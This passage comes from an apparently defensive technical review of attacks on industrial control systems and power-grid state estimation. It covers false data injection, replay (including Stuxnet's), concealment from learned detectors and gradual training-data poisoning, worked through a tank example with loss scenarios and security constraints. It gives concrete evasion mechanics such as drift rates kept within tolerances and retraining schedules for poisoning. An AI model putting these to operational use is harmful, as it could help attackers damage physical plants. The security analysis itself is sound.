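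Attackers who know only part of the grid gain little from the method. Detection was highest against such attackers because they make large changes that are not quite consistent with each other.

The team also tested two detectors that follow the estimated state over time. The first forecasts the next estimate and keeps a cumulative sum of the forecast errors, like the tank's detector, and it has the same weakness. The second relies on ordinary changes in demand moving the grid's state in only a few ways. On the 14-bus grid, six patterns of movement were enough to describe the 27 state variables. The detector measures how far the estimate is from the nearest state those patterns can produce, so it responds to the total error, however slowly it built up.

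| Drift per step | 14 buses: forecast | 14 buses: patterns | 118 buses: forecast | 118 buses: patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

On the small grid, the second detector's threshold was an error of about 0.36 degrees. On the larger grid, it missed half of the slowest attacks, and the team has not yet measured its threshold there. Each attack lasted at most 40 steps, so the detector might have caught a longer one later. The demand was simulated, and an attacker who changes many buses together in a normal pattern could still go undetected.

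Two other groups put the grid's physics into the detector. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) shows that an attacker may not need H, because a neural network can learn an approximation to it from past measurements. This makes a grid's historian, which stores those measurements, more sensitive than its contents suggest. The proposed detector uses the fact that voltage angle differences must add up to zero around any closed loop in the grid. On standard test grids it consistently identified the learned attack and outperformed several machine-learning detectors. However, an attack Hc built from the exact H satisfies every loop, so the result should hold only for attackers who have an approximation of H.

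In *Physics-Informed Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection for Digital Substations Under Multi-IED Compromise*, Park, Hong and colleagues penalised a neural network during training whenever its output broke electrical laws, such as the rule that currents into and out of a substation must balance. The network also compared each line's readings with those from the substation at the other end. In a simulated 30-bus grid it found 96% of anomalies, against 38% for an ordinary neural network, and neither raised a false alarm. It still detected anomalies when more than half of the substation's devices were sending false data, a case in which majority voting fails.

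Comparing readings with neighbouring substations probably matters as much as the learning, because an intruder in one substation does not control the readings from the next. The anomalies tested were biased, falsified or badly timed measurements. Park and colleagues do not report a test with false data made to satisfy the same laws, so the 96% does not apply to the Hc attack.

### Concealment from learned detectors

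In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested whether false readings could hide an attack on a process plant that a learned detector would otherwise catch. The detectors were neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and raise an alarm when they reproduce one badly. The researchers limited the number of sensors the attacker could change, and considered attackers with and without knowledge of the detector. On data from a water distribution testbed, changing 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack samples flagged from 68% to 12%. Replaying normal readings hid little unless the attacker controlled nearly all the sensors, because the replayed values no longer matched those from the other sensors.

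Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, examined four published detectors of other kinds. Three lost their ability to detect attacks, in some cases when the attacker merely reported a constant value. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's resilience to its checks that readings are consistent with other sensors, are consistent with their own past, and have the usual statistical spread. A detector that examines each sensor separately cannot check consistency with other sensors.

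*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) examines which detector settings leave which decisions exposed. It defines a margin as the least evidence a detector must receive for each unit of harm to a decision. If the margin is zero, an attacker can shift the decision without changing the detector's score, at least for small changes.

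The margin was measured on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where models judge the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector did well by the usual standards, flagging 83% of random corruptions of a single channel and raising false alarms on about 3% of normal cycles. Yet the margin was zero in 65% of the combinations of one to four compromised channels with one of the four decisions.

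The result depends on how many numbers the detector keeps. This one condenses 85 features into 8 numbers. When it kept 4 or fewer, the margin was zero in at least 98.9% of the combinations. An attacker can scale and shift each compromised channel, so three channels allow six adjustments and four allow eight, more than the number of values such a detector checks. When the detector kept all 85 features, no combination had a margin of zero. With the same two compromised channels, the margin also varied by a factor of several hundred between decisions. An owner should ask how well a detector protects against each hazard, because one overall score doesn't show this difference.

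The team also examined two neural-network detectors, GDN and TranAD. Neither had a margin of exactly zero, but attacks still succeeded on between 24 and 39 configurations in each training run. The margin helps an owner who can check only a few cases choose which ones. In ten checks on the hydraulic rig, ranking by margin turned up a median of four real failures, compared with two when ranking by closeness to the alarm threshold and none in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly each input affects the decision, did about as well.

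### When a hidden reading causes harm

A false reading that escapes detection does not necessarily lead to a loss. Erba and colleagues used existing datasets and left the underlying process anomaly out of their study, so the drop from 68% to 12% measures only the effect of concealment, not whether a tank overflowed. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) makes a related objection to an earlier way of generating test data, which is that anomalous data is not necessarily attack data. The paper starts instead from attack patterns that process experts designed and examines how they damage the plant.

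Chebolu and colleagues count a failure only if the decision becomes falsely reassuring and no alarm sounds. Manipulations designed only to shift the decision as far as possible caused the largest number of wrong decisions, but they set off the alarm at least 94.8% of the time.

The harm also depends on where the false value enters. Erba and Tippenhauer distinguish readings falsified before they reach the controller from readings falsified afterward. On the tank, falsifying the level between the sensor and the PLC makes the PLC overfill the tank, so it is a cause of UCA-4. If the level is falsified between the PLC and the historian, the PLC still receives the true value and the tank stays at 1.0 m. This is dangerous only in combination with something else, such as a forged command to the inlet valve. The false level is then a cause of UCA-5, because it gives the operator no reason to close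 the inlet.

The four test scenarios in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* also distinguish between what the PLC receives and what the historian stores. They are based on two attacks on SWaT with known physical results. One falsifies a level reading, which can empty a tank, and the other manipulates a valve and pump, which can make a tank overflow.

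False readings lead to harm less directly in grids. Liu and colleagues note that the damage depends on how the control centre responds to the wrong estimate, and that experienced operators may notice the error. Even undetected false data produces no unsafe control action unless the estimate provokes a command, so an analyst should write down that command, such as cutting a generator's output to relieve an overload that does not exist.

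### Rules from data and rules from design

One defence is to check invariants, rules that hold in every normal state of the plant. For example, if a valve is open, the flow behind it is not zero. Maiti, Yoong and colleagues compared two ways to obtain these rules on SWaT in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Software can mine the historian for conditions that always occur together, or engineers can derive the rules from what the plant is supposed to do, such as opening an inlet valve only when its tank is low.

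Mined rules take little effort to produce, but they reflect only what happened while the data historian was recording. In four of the five SWaT datasets, one backup pump never ran, so a checker built on this data may treat the pump's first legitimate use as an attack. Maiti and colleagues raised the false-alarm rate above 60% by altering the recorded states of pairs of pumps. More elaborate changes raised the share of missed attacks by up to 20%.

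They then wrote nine checkers from the design, which caught four of their five types of attack. The fifth type combined devices in different stages of the plant, and no design requirement connected those devices. Rules from design take more manual work, but engineers can write them before the plant has produced any data. The study used altered recorded data, so it covers detection but not physical harm.

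Neither kind of rule can confirm that the slow drift on the tank is an attack. The inlet is designed to deliver twice what the pump removes, so it should be open for half the time the pump runs. During the drift it would be open for 55% of that time. A pump that removed 2.2 litres per second would also produce 55%, so the rule cannot distinguish the attack from a small error in the model.

A second measurement of the level can stop the error from accumulating. In a separate test on crop data, Chebolu and colleagues found six combinations of compromised sources that could change a yield estimate without detection. Adding a direct check on one source left two, and a check on another removed them all. The pressure gauge at the foot of the tank would have the same effect, because the detector could compare two levels directly instead of comparing each reading with the last, and the tolerance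 would then apply to the total error. An attacker could still hold the reported level just inside the tolerance indefinitely, but the tank would be only slightly overfull and would remain safe.

The second measurement has to be one the attacker cannot alter. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls all the sensors and actuators can drive a plant to an unsafe state while every residual stays at zero.

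### The drift as a loss scenario

The tank example can now go into the analysis as a scenario for UCA-4, in which the PLC keeps holding the inlet open after the level has passed 1.0 m [H-1]:

The process is drawing solution from the tank, and the true level is 1.0 m. An attacker replaces the level reading between the sensor and the PLC with values that fall 1 millimetre further below the true level at each sample. The level in the PLC's process model stays near 1.0 m, so the PLC opens the inlet too often. The detector's sum stays at zero, and the operator's display and high-level alarm use the same false value. The true level reaches 1.5 m after 83 minutes. If the float switch or its valve fails, the tank overflows 100 minutes after the attack starts.

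The scenario states what is false, what the PLC then believes, what it does and which protection remains. It also gives a deadline, from which the analyst can derive security constraints:

- SC-1: The plant must alert the operator when the level reported to the PLC and the level from the separately wired pressure gauge differ by more than 5 centimetres for one minute.
- SC-2: The operator must read the sight glass more often than the time in which a reading held at the detector's tolerance could bring the tank to the float switch.
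- SC-3: Anyone who changes the detector's tolerance or limit must first recalculate that time.

With SC-1, the alert comes after just over nine minutes, at a true level of about 1.06 m, 90 minutes before the level reaches the rim. A slower drift would delay the alert but would not raise the level at which it comes. SC-2 requires a reading at least every 83 minutes with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, and every 41 minutes with 2 millimetres.

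SC-1 could raise a false alert because the gauge infers depth from weight. At a depth of 1 m, a batch of solution that is 5% denser reads 5 centimetres too high. To avoid this, the owners could widen the allowed difference to 20 centimetres, but an attacker could then raise the true level to about 1.2 m without being detected. That level is still 0.3 m below the float switch.

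## Replay of normal readings, from Stuxnet to learned detectors

To hide the slow drift on the tank, the attacker had to calculate each false reading from a model of the process. A replay needs no model because the attacker reuses genuine readings. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) traces researchers' interest in replay to Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

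### What Stuxnet did to the control loop

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges grouped into cascades of 164. The centrifuges often broke, so each had three fast valves that could isolate it while the others kept running. Isolating too many in one stage of a cascade raised the gas pressure, so every stage also had an exhaust valve. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) calls these valves and the PLCs that controlled them the Cascade Protection System, and shows that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the plant.

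| | Valve attack (early version) | Speed attack (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Close the isolation valves of 110 centrifuges in a cascade | Spin the rotors at 84,600 rpm and, a month later, slow them to 120 rpm; normal speed is 63,000 rpm |
| Plant's own control program | Ran on replayed inputs, and its outputs had no effect | Stood still for up to 50 minutes |
| Operators' displays | The same 21 seconds of normal readings, in a loop | Normal speeds |
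| Protection | Became the means of attack | Kept working |

In the valve attack, the malicious code sat inside the PLC, between the electrical signals and the plant's program. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes how the code waited for steady operation, took 21 snapshots of the inputs one second apart and replayed them while it closed the valves. Gas kept entering through the feed stage but could not leave. The code waited up to about two hours for the pressure to reach five times its normal value, at which the gas could turn solid. Near the end, it also blocked any attempt to change the valves.

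The replay did not cover the separate pressure controllers that operated the exhaust valves, which would have opened as the pressure rose. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the controllers' sensors so that any pressure counted as normal. He takes the first fifteen of the devices that Symantec calls "auxiliary valves" to be the relief valves, whereas Symantec places them in the gas flow between stages. An analyst would have to settle this before drawing the control structure, because a relief valve protects the process and a flow valve is part of it.

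According to Langner, the 21-second recording belonged only to Stuxnet's valve attack, though accounts often associate it with the speed attack. In the speed attack, the suspended program stopped updating the PLC's memory, so a display reading that memory would have kept showing the last normal speeds. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* instead describes the malware recording earlier speeds and playing them back to the display software. The choice of constraint depends on which explanation is right, because a counter that the control program advances on every cycle would expose a frozen memory, but a playback could include the counter.

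Neither analysis establishes how much damage Stuxnet did. McDonald and colleagues do not determine whether the valve attack succeeded, and Langner notes that the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had another cause. He adds that staff could have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

### Nourian and Madnick's systems analysis

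Nourian and Madnick applied CAST to Stuxnet in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems* (2015). CAST, the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA, uses the same kind of control structure but starts from a loss that has already happened. Nourian and Madnick's control structure for Stuxnet runs from the operator through the display and the supervisory software to three controllers, which handle rotor speed, enrichment level and sensor data.

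They list five threats instead of unsafe control actions. In the one that concerns commands, the plant carries out the malware's operations instead of the operator's. The other four concern feedback. Controllers receive false results, the malicious operations stay hidden from the supervisory software, the system as a whole loses information about what the centrifuges are doing, and results arrive late. They identify five of sixteen control loops as the main contributors, with 35 potential threats.

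Most of the constraints they find missing are checks. No component verified that a result was correct or that a command came from a legitimate source, and the sensors had no protected channel to the controllers. They propose a separate verification controller that simulates each requested operation and compares the simulated result with the reported one. They argue that a component-by-component failure analysis would have missed the problem because every sensor was working properly. They conclude that designers could have dealt with the weaknesses before the plant was built.

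### How much of that is hindsight

Nourian and Madnick describe their work as "primarily a post event analysis". They derived the threats partly from Stuxnet and drew only the components relevant to it. A designer working beforehand would not have known which five of the sixteen loops to worry about. Their only finding that goes beyond the past attack is the threat of late results, which Stuxnet did not use.

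A better test is the valve attack on the same plant, which Langner and Symantec had both described in 2013. Nourian and Madnick discuss rotor speed but not the isolation valves. Some of their general findings, such as a "lack of input verification", would also cover a valve command, but they would fit almost any plant of that period, so they would not have helped the owners decide where to start.

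One of their remedies, a protected channel from sensor to PLC, would also have failed, because it protects readings only until they arrive and Stuxnet replaced them inside the PLC. The verification controller would have helped only if it received the sensors' signals by a path that bypassed the PLC.

Still, an analyst with no knowledge of the malware could have written the important entries. As an illustration, here are three for Natanz in the form used for the tank:

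- The protection system isolates a healthy centrifuge while gas is still entering and the rest of its stage is already isolated.
- The pressure controller does not open the exhaust valve while the stage pressure is above its limit.
- The drive controller raises the rotor speed above its safe limit while the rotor holds gas.

All three follow from what the plant's engineers knew, since they had fitted the exhaust valves to deal with excess pressure. In step four, asking how each entry could arise leads to a false pressure reading, and then to a gauge whose reading the PLC cannot alter. So analysis at the design stage could have identified the hazards and the main constraint. The case is much weaker that it would have predicted this attack, or that the owners would have paid for the gauge.

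A fair trial would give analysts the design documents of a plant whose attack they had not heard of. Ledwaba and Venter's test of a different risk model on Stuxnet is open to the same objection. Patlolla et al. (2018), in *An Approach for Formal Analysis of the Security of a Water Treatment Testbed*, came closer to such a trial. They searched a working testbed for points where an attacker could hide critical information, and used the results to write invariants and suggest design changes.

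### A replay on the tank

Suppose an attacker records the tank's level readings during normal running, later replays them to the PLC, and forges an "open" command between the PLC and the inlet valve. The true level rises 1 millimetre per second.

In normal running, the reported level alternates between 1.00 m, where the PLC releases the valve, and 0.99 m, where it opens it. When the recording is replayed, the PLC makes the same decisions again. The detector receives the level, the PLC's command and the pump's state, so its inputs show the level falling after every release and rising after every "open" command, as its model predicts. At worst, the first replayed reading is off by 1 centimetre. This adds 8 millimetres to the detector's sum, far below the 4-centimetre limit, and the sum returns to zero four readings later.

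More training data does not help a model detect a replay, because every replayed value was normal when it was recorded, and the recording may even be part of the model's training data. Only information from outside the recording, such as the current commands, another sensor or the time, can reveal the replay.

The table shows the time from the start of the replay to the alarm, ignoring noise. The last row adds the pressure gauge and its alert rule, SC-1 (a 5-centimetre difference lasting one minute).

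| Detector's inputs | Steady running | Pump stops as the replay starts |
|---|---|---|
| Past level readings only | No alarm | No alarm |
| Level, valve command, pump state | No alarm | 1 minute |
| The same, plus the gauge | Just under 2 minutes | 1 minute |

When the pump stops, the model expects a steady level with the inlet shut and a rise of 2 centimetres per reading with it open. The recording still shows a fall of 1 centimetre with the inlet shut and a rise of 1 centimetre with it open, so every reading is off by 1 centimetre and the sum passes its limit on the sixth. This exposes the replay only if the pump stops during it. An attacker who records steady running and waits for steady running before replaying it, as Stuxnet did, avoids detection by this check.

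Sensor noise does not repeat exactly, so a simple check can detect a short loop like the one at Natanz by finding the repeated run of digits, without machine learning. A longer recording, or one with slightly altered values, would get past this check.

As a loss scenario, the replay belongs to UCA-5, in which the operator leaves the inlet open as the level rises [H-1]:

An attacker replays normal level readings to the PLC and holds the inlet open with a forged command. The level in the PLC's process model stays near 1.0 m, and the PLC's commands to release the valve have no effect. The display and the high-level alarm use the replayed value, so the operator has no reason to act. The tank fills as fast as it does with the frozen reading, and only the float switch can stop the inflow.

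### Why the residual returns to normal

The result for the tank is one case of a more general result. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under certain stability conditions, a detector that compares predicted with received readings eventually catches replay no more often than it raises false alarms.

A process with one variable shows why. Let z(k) be the detector's forecast of the state before reading y(k) arrives. The controller bases its command on the corrected estimate, so the next forecast is

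z(k+1) = (A + BL) × (z(k) + K(y(k) − z(k)))

Here A is the share of the state that carries over to the next step, B is the effect of a command, L converts the estimate into a command, and K is the weight given to a new reading. During a replay the readings are the same as during the recording, so the forecasts in both periods follow the same equation with the same inputs. Subtracting one from the other leaves the gap d between them:

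d(k+1) = a × d(k), where a = (A + BL)(1 − K)

With A = 1, B = 1, L = −0.5 and K = 0.6, a is 0.2, and less than 1% of the gap remains after three readings. From then on, every residual nearly equals the one from the recording, so the alarm sounds almost only where it would have sounded during the recording.

### A secret signal in the commands

*Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) proposed countermeasures that give up some control performance for a better chance of detecting replay attacks. The best known is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. This helps reveal replayed readings because they show the effect of an old signal instead of the current one.

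In the equation above, adding a random amount e(k) to each command gives

d(k+1) = a × d(k) + B × (e(k) − e(k−T))

where T is the time since the recording. The two random amounts differ, so the gap never closes. Suppose the normal residual has a standard deviation of 1 and the alarm sounds beyond 3, which happens by chance on 0.27% of readings. A watermark with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the alarm rate during a replay to 1.5% of readings, and one of 1 raises it to almost 9%. The detector knows the signal, so there are no extra false alarms in normal running, but the larger signal also disturbs the process more.

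The tank's valve is either open or shut, so its watermark has to be in the timing. The PLC could hold the inlet open for one more reading at randomly chosen releases, one in three on average. The true level would then rise to 1.01 m while a replayed level fell to 0.99 m. This 2-centimetre residual would add 1.8 centimetres to the sum, and the five readings before the next mark would remove 1 centimetre. If the marks were evenly spaced, the fourth would trigger the alarm about four minutes into the attack, with the true level near 1.24 m. The watermark would sometimes leave the tank 1 centimetre too full.

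The watermark is itself a command, so the analyst should put it through the four types of unsafe control action. A mark given while a crew has the inlet pipe open would create H-3. This leads to a constraint:

- SC-4: The PLC must not add a mark while a maintenance permit is open on the inlet or the gauge reads more than 1.1 m.

The method also depends on secrecy, and an intruder inside the PLC can read each mark before it reaches the valve. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the random signal instead, so that a dishonest sensor does not know it. Even then, an attacker who can observe the valve and has a model of the process can calculate the correct echo. Such a model may be easy to obtain, since Li notes in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations* that simulators for many critical systems are on the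 open market.

Most of the theory also assumes linear processes. Chen and colleagues extend it to nonlinear ones, but their guarantee holds only if a command affects the reading immediately or a direct channel is added. A tank's level, for example, responds only gradually, as liquid accumulates. Learned models may help here. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) uses one to predict how a camera's view should respond to a marked command, so the designer does not need equations for the image.

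### Signed readings and independent measurements

A sensor can also attach the time and a cryptographic signature to each reading, so that the receiver can reject old ones. This leaves the process undisturbed. Chen and colleagues describe a related approach, in which sensor and receiver encode and decode readings with matching random numbers, and point out that both ends need shared information or an extra channel. On the tank:

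- SC-5: A device other than the PLC must check the time and signature of every level reading and alert the operator if a reading is more than 20 seconds old.

A delay of 20 seconds hides at most 2 centimetres of rise. The check has to run outside the PLC, because Stuxnet replaced the readings inside it. A signature shows only that the sensor sent the value, so a sensor with a false calibration would sign false readings.

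A separate measurement avoids these difficulties. The pressure gauge reveals the replay in under two minutes, without requiring a secret or disturbing the process. An operator reading the sight glass is a weaker substitute because SC-2 sets the interval between readings to suit the slow drift. A replay with a forged "open" command can fill the tank to the rim in ten minutes, long before the next reading is due.

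## Corrupted training data in learned detectors

Unlike a replay attack, poisoning changes the detector's model through its training data, so that the detector later raises no alarm for a state it would once have flagged. An attacker gets repeated chances to do this because owners keep retraining their detectors.

### Retraining as a control loop

Industrial processes drift as pumps wear, products change and water gets colder in winter. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review covering power grids, lists noise, the environment, seasons and factors missing from the model as causes of drift. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) cite two public datasets collected from one testbed at different times. The process had drifted so far between them that a detector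 trained on the older data was useless until researchers retrained it.

The grid review advises letting recent data override old assumptions it contradicts, while keeping those that still hold. This works well when the data is genuine, but it gives the most weight to whatever an attacker has sent recently.

Retraining forms a loop in which the historian supplies readings, training turns them into a model, a person or script installs the model, and the model determines which new readings raise an alarm. Kravchik and his co-authors assume that only readings that raised no alarm go into the next training set, so each model's alarms determine which data train the next model. The loop may include another company, since vendors train commercial detectors on data from the customer's plant, according to *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*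 (2023). It may also run without anyone checking the data. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) concerns detectors that learn from one example at a time, without labels, because labels rarely arrive in time.

Step three of STPA passes over the transfer of training data, but installing the retrained model is a command, and the analyst can put it through the four types. For the tank, with a detector that may close the inlet, this gives three entries:

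- UCA-39: The approver does not install a retrained model after a new pump has changed the tank's normal rates, and the old model keeps closing the inlet [H-2].
- UCA-40: The approver installs a model that raises no alarm when the reported level stands still while the tank fills [H-1].
- UCA-41: The approver installs a model trained on the first hours after a restart, before the tank has settled into its normal cycle [H-2].

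The fourth type does not apply, because an installation has no duration.

### The poisoned tank

The following loss scenario leads to UCA-40:

Each month a script refits the tank's model to the previous month's readings and installs it if there have been no false alarms. An attacker alters the signal between the level sensor and the PLC so that the reported level rises and falls slightly less than the real one. The difference from the forecast stays within the detector's tolerance of 2 millimetres per reading, and the tank stays near 1.0 m. The historian stores the readings as normal, and each new model forecasts a smaller rise when the inlet is open. After the fourth retraining, the attacker freezes the reported level just below 1.0 m, so the PLC holds the inlet open, and no alarm sounds.

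The table shows how the detector would respond to the frozen reading after each retraining, assuming no noise and a fixed alarm limit of 4 centimetres.

| Retrainings on altered data | Forecast rise per reading, inlet open | Alarm after | True level at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mm | 1 minute | 1.06 m |
| 1 | 8 mm | 1 minute 10 seconds | 1.07 m |
| 2 | 6 mm | 1 minute 50 seconds | 1.11 m |
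| 3 | 4 mm | 3 minutes 30 seconds | 1.21 m |
| 4 | 2 mm | No alarm | The float switch acts at 1.5 m |

Comparing each model only with the previous one would show a change of 2 millimetres every time. The detector still works fairly well after two retrainings, so a test at that point might reassure the owners.

A longer training window would slow the attack considerably. If the script refitted the model to the past twelve months of data instead of the past month, the same attack would need 28 retrainings, or more than two years.

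### Gradual poisoning in experiments

One research group has revised its answer to whether gradual poisoning would defeat a real detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings, on data from the SWaT water testbed. They retrained it repeatedly while falsifying one sensor, and found gradual poisoning harder than feared. None of the ten attacks could be hidden at full size. Four could be hidden once they were made smaller, but adding two related signals to the model stopped three of those, and a lower alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

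The 2021 paper largely overturned this. It covered seven attacks that falsify a tank's level, three of them meant to cause an overflow. Poisoning could hide all seven from a detector that examined two readings at a time, and six from one that examined thirty. For two of the attacks, the model used the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in 2020. The researchers had to reconstruct the attacks on normal data, so the tests were not identical, but the extra signals can't be counted on as a defence.

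Kravchik and colleagues still saw some inherent robustness, because hiding an attack often took more altered data than the original training set contained. The successful attacks on SWaT needed between 1 and 39 altered batches, with the model retrained after each. With monthly retraining, 39 batches would take more than three years, during which ordinary changes in the plant could undo the poisoning. With nightly retraining, they would take less than six weeks.

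Recorded data cannot show how a plant's controllers would react to a false reading, so Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, moved to a simulated chemical plant with working controllers. An attacker who falsified one sensor tried to force a shutdown in another part of the process. Poisoning succeeded in all four scenarios, using 4 to 11 altered batches. In three of them, the detector's alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to none. In the fourth they fell from 349 to 7, all just before the shutdown and too late to help.

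The altered readings also disturbed the plant, because the controllers acted on them. In one scenario, the plant shut down more often with poisoning, and in response to smaller attacks. An attacker could therefore trip the plant while still preparing the main attack, so owners should delay retraining after an unexplained disturbance until the cause is known.

These experiments assume an attacker who knows the detector completely. When the 2022 team reused false data prepared for the autoencoder against a different kind of neural network, it did not hide the attack in any of 70 tests. Running two detectors side by side also helped. In one test on artificial signals, the attack succeeded after 5 to 8 altered batches against either detector alone, and after 62 against the pair. A lower threshold made many attacks fail, and on SWaT the researchers could reduce it to a quarter of its default value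 without causing false alarms.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Corrupted data can also arrive all at once, with no attacker involved. A plant may have an incident that nobody labels, or an engineer may misalign the times of a known attack when exporting the historian's records. The next model trained on those records then learns the incident or attack as normal.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested how corrupted training data affects eleven detectors, using SWaT data with about 450,000 records of 44 signals. The detectors trained only on records marked normal. The team contaminated these with one of three kinds of record: randomly chosen attack records, attack records that resembled normal operation, or normal records altered with random noise. The contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of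 the clean training data. The team did not contaminate the data used to set thresholds or run the final test.

| Detector | What it uses to judge a record | F1, clean data | Attack records missed, clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reproduction of 30-record sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density around its nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.660 |
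| ABOD | Angles to its nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reproduction of single records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | A simplified linear model of all signals | 0.81 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | A histogram of each signal | 0.77 | 34% | 0.007 |
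| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.73 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.126 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the clean training data cut the scores of four of the five detectors that scored best on clean data by about half or more. LOF fell from 0.88 to 0.40 and ABOD from 0.87 to 0.31. The reason is easiest to see in KNN, where five records of an attack that sit close together in the training data give any later record like them five near neighbours, so it looks normal. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole dataset, so a few bad records barely change them. Noise did little harm to any detector, but the tests covered only one noise level.

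The detector whose score falls least when its training data is corrupted can still be a poor choice. Isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the SVM as a compromise. PCA's lowest score was 0.77, when LOF had dropped to 0.22.

The drops for the neighbour-based detectors are probably larger than most plants would see. The study split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so the training data for those detectors could include records from the same attack they were tested on, taken only seconds earlier. In another respect the study is lenient, because it set thresholds using clean, labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted historian is unlikely to have.

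### Constraints on retraining

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far false data can move a very simple detector. It stores the average of recent examples and flags anything farther from that average than a fixed radius. If an attacker supplies all the new data, the average moves steadily for as long as the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, genuine examples pull the average back. With a shift of D radii, the two effects balance when

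ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the training data can never move the average by more than about 0.05 radii. In a test on web traffic, an attack that needed a shift of 0.18 radii succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the data and failed at 14%. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives guarantees against attackers who adapt their false data during learning. These guarantees also depend on the share of the data the attacker controls.

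An attacker who controls the tank's level signal supplies all of its recent readings, but the owners can reduce the attacker's share of the training data by mixing in old data. Suppose half of every training set is a fixed reference in which the level rises 10 millimetres per reading. Once the forecast has dropped to 8, the lowest rise the attacker can report without using up the alarm limit is 6. The average of 10 and 6 is 8, so the forecast never goes lower, and the detector still catches the frozen reading in 70 seconds.

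The analyst can now write these constraints:

- SC-6: At least half of every training set must come from reference data that engineers have checked against a separate instrument and stored where nobody can alter it over the plant network.
- SC-7: Retraining must not change the detector's tolerance or alarm limit by more than 10% at a time, or by more than 25% in total since the last full review.
- SC-8: Before installation, staff must test the new model and the original one on the reference data and on a simulated frozen reading. The new model must raise no alarm on the reference data and must catch the frozen reading before the true level passes 1.1 m.
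- SC-9: A process engineer who did not train the model must approve it after comparing its forecasts with the rated flows of the inlet and pump.

SC-6 can cause false alarms when the plant itself changes. If the owners fit a pump that removes 3 litres per second, the level rises only 5 millimetres per reading with the inlet open, but the half-frozen model forecasts 7.5 millimetres. The detector would raise a false alarm about every 14 minutes until engineers recorded a new reference.

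SC-7 needs its limit on total growth because, under the 10% rule alone, a tolerance of 2 millimetres could grow to 6.3 in a year of monthly retraining. In *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) showed similar widening with data from 200 household electricity meters. False training data spread the learned limits apart, so later false readings passed. Changing how the training weighed errors reduced the harm, with a trade-off in false alarms. Kloft and Laskov avoid the problem by keeping the radius fixed, and a plant whose sensors have steady noise could do the same with its tolerance.

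SC-8 would stop the tank scenario at the second retraining. The model produced by that retraining detects the frozen reading only at 1.11 m, and it raises an alarm on the genuine reference data within four minutes because the real level rises faster than the model forecasts. Kloft and Laskov similarly suspend updates when the false alarm rate exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5% in their experiments.

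Rising false alarms are also the usual sign of non-malicious drift, which calls for retraining. A script that uses only the alarm count cannot distinguish drift from corrupted training data, and a contractor who has never seen the tank may not do much better. The process engineer in SC-9 can work out that 4 litres per second in and 2 out should raise the level 1 centimetre every 10 seconds, and would question a model that forecast 2 millimetres. The engineer cannot read this rate directly from a neural network, so has to run the network on a few simple situations and check its forecasts.

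The gauge comparison in SC-1 involves no training, so poisoning the detector does not weaken it. During the months of preparation, the reported level stays within a centimetre of the true one, and the gauge gives no alert. Once the attacker freezes the reading, the operator receives an alert in just under two minutes, as in the replay.

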